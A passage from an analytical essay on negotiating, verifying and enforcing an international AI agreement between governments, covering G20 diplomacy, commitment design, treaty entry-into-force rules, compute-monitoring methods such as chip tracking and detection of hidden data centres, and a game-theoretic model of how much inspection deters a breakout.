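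The G20 is far from universal, but it includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either country can block the compact. China has called for shared rules and technical standards, as Xi did in Shanghai in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States has opposed them. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure, according to the Associated Press' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

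Governments that favour a global pact can start without the countries that lead in AI, but they gain less that way. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries called for mandatory tests and asked UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, check compliance and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Most of the signatories have no frontier developer to restrain. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to the Lithuanian report *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* (Diena.lt).

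The wide route is also slow. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

How many parties an agreement needs depends on what they promise to do. A limit on compute needs the United States and China from the start. The few countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines need to join soon afterwards, because they could otherwise supply a country outside the agreement. Adding many more members after that would help little. Incident alerts become more useful with every country that joins, since an escaped or stolen model can cause damage anywhere, and joining requires little of them. Allied and neutral countries could therefore start with alerts while the United States and China negotiate compute limits with each other.

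### What is on the table

Negotiators often agree on principles first and numbers later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to study the ozone layer and exchange information, but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those cuts two years later. On climate change, governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on emission targets in Kyoto in 1997. This order suits parties whose gains are hard to compare, because they can build institutions and common evidence before they argue about how to share the burdens.

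Broad principles can also hide the disagreement. Washington and Beijing could both accept Burnham's first guardrail, "AI does what we want", without agreeing on who "we" are. A principle becomes a commitment only when someone specifies what a developer has to do and by when.

Negotiators can turn principles into terms by working from a single text. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators drafted an agreement between Egypt and Israel, asked each side what was wrong with it, and revised it, going through about 23 drafts in 13 days. Because the two delegations only had to criticise the mediators' draft, they didn't have to make offers that the other could treat as a new starting point, or reveal how much each clause was worth to them.

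The drafter gains influence in return, because the parties tend to keep whatever nobody objects to. Britain may be hoping for this role. Its AI Security Institute planned to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. The institute has the money to write a serious draft. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, so China may not see it as neutral.

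### Separate pledges or one common commitment

Each party can announce its own contribution, as countries do under the Paris Agreement and as AI developers did at Seoul. Alternatively, the parties can negotiate a single number that applies to all of them.

Suppose four governments can each hold back AI development by some number of units. Every unit, whoever supplies it, is worth 3 to each of two worried governments and 2 to each of two less worried ones. A government gives up *x*²/2 to hold back *x* units, so it gives up more for each further unit than for the last. Each government measures what it gains and gives up on its own scale.

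If the governments pledge separately, each stops adding units once another would do that government more harm than good. The two worried governments pledge to hold back 3 units each and the other two pledge 2 each, for a total of 10. If instead each government proposes one figure for all four and the lowest proposal binds everyone, each unit a government accepts brings three more from the others. The worried governments then propose 12 units and the less worried ones 8, so all four hold back 8, for a total of 32.

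| | Separate pledges | Common commitment of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total restraint | 10 | 32 |
| Net gain of a worried government | 25.5 | 64 |
| Net gain of a less worried government | 18 | 32 |

The rule also gives governments no reason to misstate the commitment they want, and it doesn't require anyone to compare one government's gain with another's. If a less worried government wants 8 but proposes 6, it gets a weaker commitment than it wants. If a more worried government wants 12 but proposes 15, the outcome doesn't change.

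Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this idea in a laboratory in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Groups of four people, who differed in what they gained and lost by cooperating, negotiated contributions to a shared good. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, they communicated only through computers, earned money based on the results, and received instructions that never mentioned climate change. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, some negotiated a common package with a different figure for each member, as in the Kyoto Protocol, and some negotiated a single minimum for everyone. The single minimum produced substantially more cooperation than either alternative, both when the agreement was enforceable and when the members had to sustain it themselves.

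A party that can bargain over its own commitment has a reason to plead hardship. If every party is held to the same commitment, it can ease its own burden only by easing everyone's. The Kyoto-style result matters for AI because tailored commitments look fairer when parties differ.

Paris relies on a different remedy, publishing and reviewing each country's pledge. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this "pledge and review" approach in a 2016 experiment. Participants chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then decided how much to pay. In some versions, they also reviewed one another's conduct. The review affected what people said they would do more than what they paid. For AI, this suggests that publishing developers' safety policies side by side will improve the policies more than the developers' behaviour.

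A common commitment has two weaknesses. First, the least willing party sets the level. If one of the less worried governments valued each unit at only 0.5, it would propose 2, and the four would hold back 8 units in total, less than the 8.5 they would pledge separately. The other three would do better to agree on 6 units each without it. Second, a government may prefer to stay out. If a less worried government in the original example did so, the other three would each hold back 6 units. It would still benefit from those units, and would gain 38 instead of the 32 it would gain by joining.

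The commitment also needs a number that means roughly the same thing for everyone. The same compute cap can require a deep cut from one party and nothing from another. It would be easier to agree on the number of days of outside testing before release, or on the length of the waiting period Amodei proposed between training a model and using it for research. Governments could negotiate either as a single figure and raise it as models became more dangerous.

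### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg's best-known experiments concern disasters that strike when a group does too little to prevent them. In the 2012 study, students in groups of ten could contribute chips to avoid a loss that would hit all of them. In one version, they knew the group needed to contribute 150 chips. In another, they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, and they learned it after contributing. Two further versions made the size of the loss uncertain. Ten groups played each version, and everyone could announce proposals and pledges before contributing.

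Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, they almost always failed. They still talked about cooperating, but pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

Uncertainty about how much prevention is needed can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of ten players loses 15 in a disaster, and each unit of prevention costs the player who supplies it 1. If the group knows it needs exactly 50 units and the others have supplied 45, the last player can save 15 by paying 5. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, one more unit lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is worth 1.50 to the whole group but only 0.15 to the player who pays 1 for it, so each player would rather the others paid.

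Reducing the uncertainty can be enough, even if some remains. If the players in this example know that the threshold lies between 45 and 54, each further unit in that range lowers the risk by ten points. That makes the unit worth 1.50 to the player who contributes it, which is more than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in 2014 and found that groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide.

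AI is currently on the wrong side of this line. Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point", but the institute that advised him wrote that it remained "highly uncertain" whether AI capabilities would outrun human control. Nobody can name the amount of computation or the level of capability at which this would happen. Governments could still write a limit into a treaty, but agreeing on one doesn't by itself solve the problem. The groups in the experiment also proposed targets, and their members still knew that a little cheating would probably make no difference. A treaty limit needs a penalty for exceeding it, or evidence that narrows down where the real danger begins.

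Students played these games for small sums. A cabinet, by contrast, has advisers, domestic opponents and years of dealings with its rivals, whom it can punish, bribe or reassure in ways that a student at a computer can't. But the students knew the exact range of possible thresholds, which governments don't agree on. The amounts each version produced are therefore weak evidence about treaties. The differences between versions are more informative, because they follow from incentives that a government would face too, and Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted them from theory.

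The larger difference is in how danger arises. In the experiment, contributions added up, so one generous player could make up for a stingy one. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, other developers' caution can't make up for its carelessness. A government then gains little by holding back unless it expects everyone else near the frontier to hold back too. Mutual confidence is therefore more important than the experiments suggest, and leaving a capable developer outside the agreement is more harmful.

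### The veil of uncertainty

A different kind of ignorance can help negotiators. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people accept general rules more easily when they don't know how the rules will affect them. They called this a veil of uncertainty. It describes real people who can't foresee their own future, whereas John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about people who don't know who they are.

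Suppose a rule will slow whichever country leads in AI five years from now. By its own estimate, a government would gain 12 units of benefit from the rule if it is behind by then, and lose 4 if it is ahead. If it thinks it has an even chance of leading, it expects to gain 4 on average and will sign. If it is 90 percent sure of leading, it expects to lose 2.4 and will refuse. It should sign if it thinks its chance of leading is below 75 percent.

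Countries may find it easier to reach an agreement before they know who will benefit most. The Outer Space Treaty may be an example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, before either knew who would land people on the Moon first, and agreed that no country could claim territory there. In 1998, Seonglin Na and Hyun Song Shin used a model with three countries to show that an environmental agreement can be harder to form after the countries have learned who will benefit most.

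The veil of uncertainty about who will lead in AI is thin because the United States is confident of staying ahead. China's belief that it can catch up doesn't add uncertainty, since each side then expects the future to favour it. Negotiators can try to make it less clear whom the limits will favour by starting them later, or by applying them to any developer that reaches a stated capability. Fast progress may help, because an unexpected method could change who leads even within a two-year delay. But the limits give no protection until they start, and parties tend to bargain harder over the terms of rules meant to last.

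### Unanimity, majority and weighted votes

The parties will have to make decisions after they sign, for example to change a threshold or approve an inspection. If these decisions must be unanimous, each party can block any that would make it worse off, so nobody has to compare gains. But these vetoes can also prevent any change. In the earlier example, the parties gain (9, 2, 2) from deal A, (4, 4, 3) from B and (2, 5, 4) from C. Once they have adopted any of the three, at least one party will veto a move to either of the others, so whoever chooses the starting deal determines the result.

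A simple majority would choose C, because parties 2 and 3 both prefer it. Party 1 would then get 2 from C instead of 9 from A. Majority voting implicitly compares the parties' benefits, because it counts every party's preference equally, however strong it is. A powerful state that expects to lose such votes will refuse to join.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice between these rules as a trade-off. As the required majority rises, a party is less likely to face decisions that harm it, but decisions take longer and holdouts can demand more in return for agreeing. The best majority therefore depends on the decision. A party might accept a simple majority on the format of incident reports but insist on a veto over decisions about its largest training runs.

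Weighted votes give more say to parties that contribute more or have more at stake. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block those decisions alone. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population.

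The parties have to agree on how to weight votes, which raises all the difficulties of choosing a yardstick. If they allocated votes on AI by number of chips, a United States with 80 percent of the chips would win every vote that needed a two-thirds majority. If they allocated votes by population, India and China would dominate. A party's share of the votes can also differ from its power to affect the outcome. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs 51, any two of them can win, so the smallest has as much voting power as either of the others.

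A double majority is a practical compromise. The ozone fund uses one, so donors and recipients each have to approve decisions. An AI agreement could require the consent of both the United States and China, plus a majority of the other members. The two countries would each have a veto, as on the council in MIRI's draft, but they couldn't impose new rules on the other members without majority support among them.

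The parties can also change what happens when they fail to agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. A similar rule for AI could let a technical body tighten a threshold unless the members vote to reject the change. This would keep a single government from causing a dangerous delay, but a government that fears such a body will fight over the rule before signing the agreement.

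### When the agreement starts to bind

A party that fears being the only one to hold back will want an entry-into-force condition, under which nobody is bound until enough others have joined. Three treaties show how much depends on how the negotiators write it:

| Treaty | Condition | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
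| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | September 1996 | Not in force |

The Montreal Protocol took effect on the earliest date its text allowed. By then, its parties accounted for about four-fifths of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, enough to make their cuts worthwhile. They hadn't needed China or India, whose consumption was still small, and could bring them in later with help from the protocol's fund. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

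Kyoto's condition also took countries' emissions into account. The United States, the largest emitter, had produced 36 percent of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could reach the required 55 percent only with Russia, which had produced 17 percent. Russia used this position to obtain more generous credit for its forests and, in May 2004, the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. It ratified the protocol that November. The condition had given the most bargaining power to a country that had to give up almost nothing, because its emissions had already collapsed.

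The test-ban treaty lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and it can't take effect until all of them ratify it. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each state had been 95 percent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10 percent. The treaty has still had some influence. In the twenty years after 1998, only North Korea carried out nuclear tests. But because the treaty never took effect, a state that wants to test again doesn't have to withdraw from it first.

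A demanding condition can nevertheless get a reluctant party to join. In the example of the four governments, the less worried one could gain 38 by staying outside while the others went ahead. If the commitment binds nobody until all four have joined, that government must choose between gaining 32 by joining and 18 under separate pledges, so it joins. As with the five developers, this works only if it believes the others won't go ahead without it.

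Negotiators should make a compute limit take effect only once both the United States and China have joined, because neither will restrain itself for long if the other does not. A condition based on shares of computing power could easily be met without one of them. If China had 10 percent of the world's AI chips, only a threshold above 90 percent would make its participation necessary, and that would probably give several smaller countries a veto as well. Naming the two states gives a veto only to them. Shared testing and incident alerts can begin with any two parties.

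Delays between signing and entry into force matter more for AI than they did for ozone or nuclear tests. If an AI agreement took as long to enter into force as the Kyoto Protocol did, and training efficiency tripled every year, a compute cap fixed at signing would be more than 2,000 times looser by the time it took effect. Negotiators could write a formula that lowers the cap until the agreement enters into force. The United States and China could also apply the agreement provisionally while the others ratify it, as 23 countries did with the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which never formally entered into force.

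## Monitoring: how much checking an agreement needs and can afford

Once an agreement is in force, each party wants to know whether the others are keeping to it. The main danger is a breakout, a secret advance by one party while the others comply. The others need to discover it within the response window, the time in which they can still answer it effectively. More checking makes timely discovery more likely, but it also costs more and reveals more secrets.

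### What inspectors can check

| What to check | How | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Counting chips on site, cameras, factory and sales records, signals that show a chip's rough location | Counting and cameras, yes; location signals need more secure chips | Some chips sold before the agreement have no known owner |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, visits to suspected sites | Yes, for large sites | Small or hidden sites look like ordinary buildings |
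| Training runs | Usage logs, repeating part of the work, devices on the chip or the network | Only if inspectors get very deep access | Permitted and prohibited computations look alike from outside |
| Research staff | Interviews, protection for whistleblowers, tracking where researchers work | Yes | Staff may lie or be afraid to speak |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for checking and enforcing AI agreements, describes how inspectors could follow each chip from the factory until it is installed in a monitored data centre.

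Inspectors can then visit the data centre to count the chips, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as established but invasive. A newer and less invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device answer in its place.

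Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. One solution is for a data centre to log its chips' work. Inspectors then repeat a sample of that work to check the log, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

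The records of chip use have to be nearly complete. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 chip needs about 700,000 hours to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 7.3 million chip-hours a month. Inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of those hours to rule out a prohibited run within that month, and more than 99 percent of the year's chip-hours to rule out a run spread over a year.

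Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs for new methods, and training data for prohibited improvements such as text written by other models. These reviews cover only monitored chips, so researchers with a secret data centre could still develop a banned method and use it there. Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal work that never ran on a monitored chip. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise against relying on staff alone, because what staff say can be unreliable and giving a rival access to them is a security risk.

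The reports differ on how soon governments could check training runs. Harack and colleagues think that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon. Much of the difference comes from how much intrusion each report assumes. The second report relies on physical access to make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues look for checks that could cover even military and intelligence uses without exposing them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones treaties need most, such as an on-chip meter that counts operations, are still in research and development.

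### Where hidden data centres drop out of sight

An operator can open a declared data centre to inspectors, but a government can hardly prove that it has no undeclared ones, so inspectors have to look for them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this search is the first kind of checking to fail as dangerous models need less computation. The last column of the table below uses the same chip speed as before.

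| Site, in H100 chips or the equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months |

Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips, but not sites that are much smaller. The evidence for this limit is thin, because it comes from a single program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records don't help much, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night.

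Satellites therefore already can't verify compliance with a cap as low as MIRI's, since a site of 1,000 chips can break it in a month. In time, they won't be able to verify compliance with a looser cap either. If training efficiency triples every year, a hidden project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in two years. Developers could also train one model across several small, linked sites.

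Inspectors then depend on finding the chips rather than the buildings. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the facilities it has identified house only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. These would be about 5 percent of the world's stock, enough for a thousand sites with 1,000 chips each. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to do this search only once, when the agreement starts.

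A government can probably conceal a larger site if it tries to hide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Inspectors might notice the maintenance work, and the parties could agree to place underwater microphones where such sites are feasible. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its construction would be easier to hide, for example by disguising it as mining, but inspectors might find the finished site more easily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips.

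### How much monitoring deters a breakout

No combination of these methods is certain to catch a breakout, but to deter one, the parties only need to make cheating a bad bet. Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by calculating how long a country would need to make enough uranium for one weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that AI has no equivalent figure, because nobody can reliably predict how capabilities will grow. Gan assumes such a figure and calculates how much monitoring it would require.

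In Gan's model, a leader and a follower both pause the development of stronger models, and each could secretly resume. In the main example, both countries have the same payoffs (the row country's come first):

| | Other pauses | Other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Advance** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country's payoff combines the risk of catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development. For cooperation, Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of control at 4, which the two countries split equally. Gan also assumes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2 for the delay, so each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0.

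Now suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the response window is *w* months. The chance that they discover it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. A country that cheats can therefore expect

1.0 + 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*).

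A party gains nothing by cheating if the payoff from cheating is at most 2.5, the payoff from cooperation. That requires *e*^(−*mw*) to be at most 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls 0.383 the temptation. To deter a breakout, the parties need at least 0.383/*w* findings a month.

Gan puts the window at 12 months when the pause begins, so a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the window. That chance is enough because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it is caught (1.0 instead of 2.5). The threat to restart is also believable, since a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting.

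The parties also have to be willing to accept the burden of monitoring. In the example, *m* findings a month reduce each country's benefit by 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than the race. Each country will therefore consent to at most 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible at the start because it needs only 0.032, but monitoring at that level uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperation (0.86 of 1.5).

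Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating is far from enough to prevent it. A country that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders had misjudged the odds, would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what the countries would accept. Even if monitoring used up their whole gain, they would catch a breakout in time only 49 percent of the time.

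### Why the parties need no common unit

Each country's two limits depend only on its own payoffs and monitoring costs, so nobody has to decide whether the United States gains more from a pause than China does. If we multiply all of one country's payoffs and monitoring costs by ten, its temptation is still ln(22/15) = 0.383, and the most it will accept is still 15/270 = 0.056 findings a month. Adding the same amount to all four of its payoffs also leaves both limits unchanged, because the formulas use only differences between payoffs.

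The limits on monitoring are also measured in findings a month, a unit the parties share. There must be enough monitoring to deter the more tempted country, but no more than the less willing one will accept. In one of Gan's variations, the leader would get 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half. With a 12-month window, it takes 0.024 findings a month to deter the leader and 0.040 to deter the follower. The leader would accept up to 0.058 and the follower up to 0.053. The follower is therefore both the more tempted and the less willing country, and its limits set the workable range of 0.040 to 0.053.

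Private information is still a problem. A government can judge whether monitoring is worthwhile for itself, but it has to estimate how tempted its rival is to cheat. A rival that wants fewer inspections has reason to seem less tempted than it is. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that both countries know all the payoffs.

### The clock

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats. The pause stops research on stronger models but not the construction of data centres, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner.

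| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries accept the monitoring as long as the last column is at least 1.0, the payoff from racing. This requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, and the window is shorter than that after month 18.9. More inspections could still deter cheating after that, but they would leave both countries worse off than racing. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for a deal between the United States and China, has a five-year pause.

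How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. The model no longer applies after that, because too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before both sides restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and could not reach a deal even at the start.

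Gan keeps the cost of monitoring constant, but it will probably rise as smaller sites become dangerous and inspectors have to search for more of them. After a year the window is 8.6 months, 25 percent longer than the minimum. If monitoring had become 25 percent more expensive by then, the agreement would already be at its limit.

The parties can also make cooperation last longer. If they committed to the same safety research and verified it, the pause would become safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation could last until month 25.5. Limiting the supply of new chips would more directly address the cause, which is growth in computing power. Cooperation would end after month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, but the window wouldn't shrink if computing power didn't grow at all.

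### Weaknesses of the model

The dates above are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is equally arbitrary. The November 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed. Readers can check the formulas for deterrence and consent by hand, but the response windows come from a simulation with many assumptions of its own.

The results depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk, compared with 40 percent in the example. At that risk, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario with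 a 28 percent risk, there is less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

The simulation calculates only the follower's window. Gan fixes the leader's at 12 months, although the leader's computing power also grows. If the leader's window shrank in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, cooperation would end after month 12.4.

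The 12-month window may be too long for the United States and China. Gan's follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas, and its own research adds only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. A follower with half the leader's computing power and no help from the leader's ideas would catch up in 6.0 months. That is less than the 6.89 months needed, so the two countries couldn't start an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper.

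The model also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a disaster. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for example by attacking. If it can't, the agreement is easier to sustain than Gan's dates suggest.

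Finally, adequate monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing, however good the inspectors are. Racing by both countries therefore remains an equilibrium, and the parties still need some reason to expect each other to comply. The model also leaves out false alarms, which real inspectors would sometimes raise and which could restart the race.

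### When proof of compliance exposes a party

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons also learns how the base is defended. If a rival could use this knowledge in an attack, a government may refuse an agreement it would gladly keep.

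Harack and colleagues give two historical examples. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might learn their trade secrets.

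Monitoring an AI agreement can reveal information that a rival could use. Inspectors need to know where chips are to count them, but a government whose armed forces depend on those chips would be giving its rival a list of targets. Training records could also reveal methods that took years to develop.

In Gan's example, even a small security loss from inspections would prevent a deal. After monitoring costs, cooperation is initially worth 0.64 more to each country than the race, and 0.30 more after a year. A government would refuse inspectors if it thought admitting them would reduce its security by more than this gain. If each additional inspection caused a security loss equal to its cost, the total cost of monitoring would double, and no deal would be possible.

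How much a check exposes depends on what the rival already knows. A satellite image of a data centre reveals nothing new if the rival's intelligence agencies have been photographing the site for years. Exposure also depends on how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check, which better methods can reduce.

### Checks that reveal less

The simplest methods monitor the hardware without examining what it computes. Inspectors could attach sealed meters that record how much power a chip uses and how much data it exchanges with other chips. They could also restrict the connections between chips, for example by allowing fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not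 see any code.

A more ambitious method lets inspectors test the work itself without seeing it. Harack and colleagues describe a version with four steps:

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre calculates a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data it processes. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
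3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, then run the inspectors' tests on them.
4. Only the results leave the building, so the inspectors don't see the data and the developer doesn't see the tests.

The codes could come from confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden even from the chip's operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that some governments could probably break this protection. Alternatively, separate devices on the network could record all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence without a processor that both sides trust.

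Network devices are also easier for rivals to trust, because they can use older and simpler chips that both governments could inspect or make together. Nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a hidden function in the other's design. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might develop the network devices in as little as several months. Adding new controls to AI chips would take years.

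The most automated proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would block prohibited computations immediately, so nobody would have to report on the permitted ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed about hardware methods of this kind. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

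Governments can also limit what inspectors learn about locations. Harack and colleagues suggest putting monitored chips in sealed containers that their owner can move to undisclosed places. Inspectors would know what the chips were doing but not where they were. Keeping AI data centres away from military bases would give some of the same protection without new technology.

Another option is to let inspectors see sensitive records only after a delay, when the records are less useful to a rival. But each month of delay shortens the response window by a month. In Gan's example, cooperation ends after month 18.9 with no delay, month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

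Most monitoring methods that reveal little sensitive information are still in development, while inspectors and cameras, which reveal a lot, are available now. Governments that want an agreement soon could therefore start with commercial data centres, where inspectors would see fewer military secrets, and add military data centres when less revealing methods are ready. Until then, each side would have to accept that the other could train a prohibited model on its military chips.

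## Enforcement, revision and exit

Discovering a breach protects the other parties only if someone responds, and everyone who could respond has their own reasons to act or to ignore the breach.

### Who would want to respond?

| Response | Who has to act | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending one's own restraint | The other parties | Only if they prefer racing to being overtaken |
| Withdrawing benefits, such as funds or model access | The party that supplies them | Usually, since it saves money |
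| Trade measures | Governments that trade with the violator | Only if the breach worries them more than the lost trade |
| Chip denial | The few governments and companies that control the supply | Governments perhaps, but companies lose sales |
| Loss of reputation | Anyone who might deal with the violator later | Yes, since distrust costs them little |
| Domestic courts | Judges, and whoever brings the case | Yes, if the promise is law and the courts are independent |

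A party can respond to a breach by suspending its own restraint without anyone's permission, but this punishes the compliant parties along with the violator. It is also too drastic for small breaches. Nobody would restart an AI race over a late incident report, so a party can file late without much fear of retaliation.

Chip denial is more precise. Only three companies make the high-speed memory that frontier AI chips need, and TSMC dominates their advanced packaging, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A handful of governments could therefore cut off a violator's supply of new chips, though they couldn't take back the chips it already owned. The threat also encourages countries to develop their own chip industries, as China is doing.

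Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they can't switch off one another's chips. A good reputation matters much less to a government that expects its secret model to make it dominant than to one that will need trading partners later.

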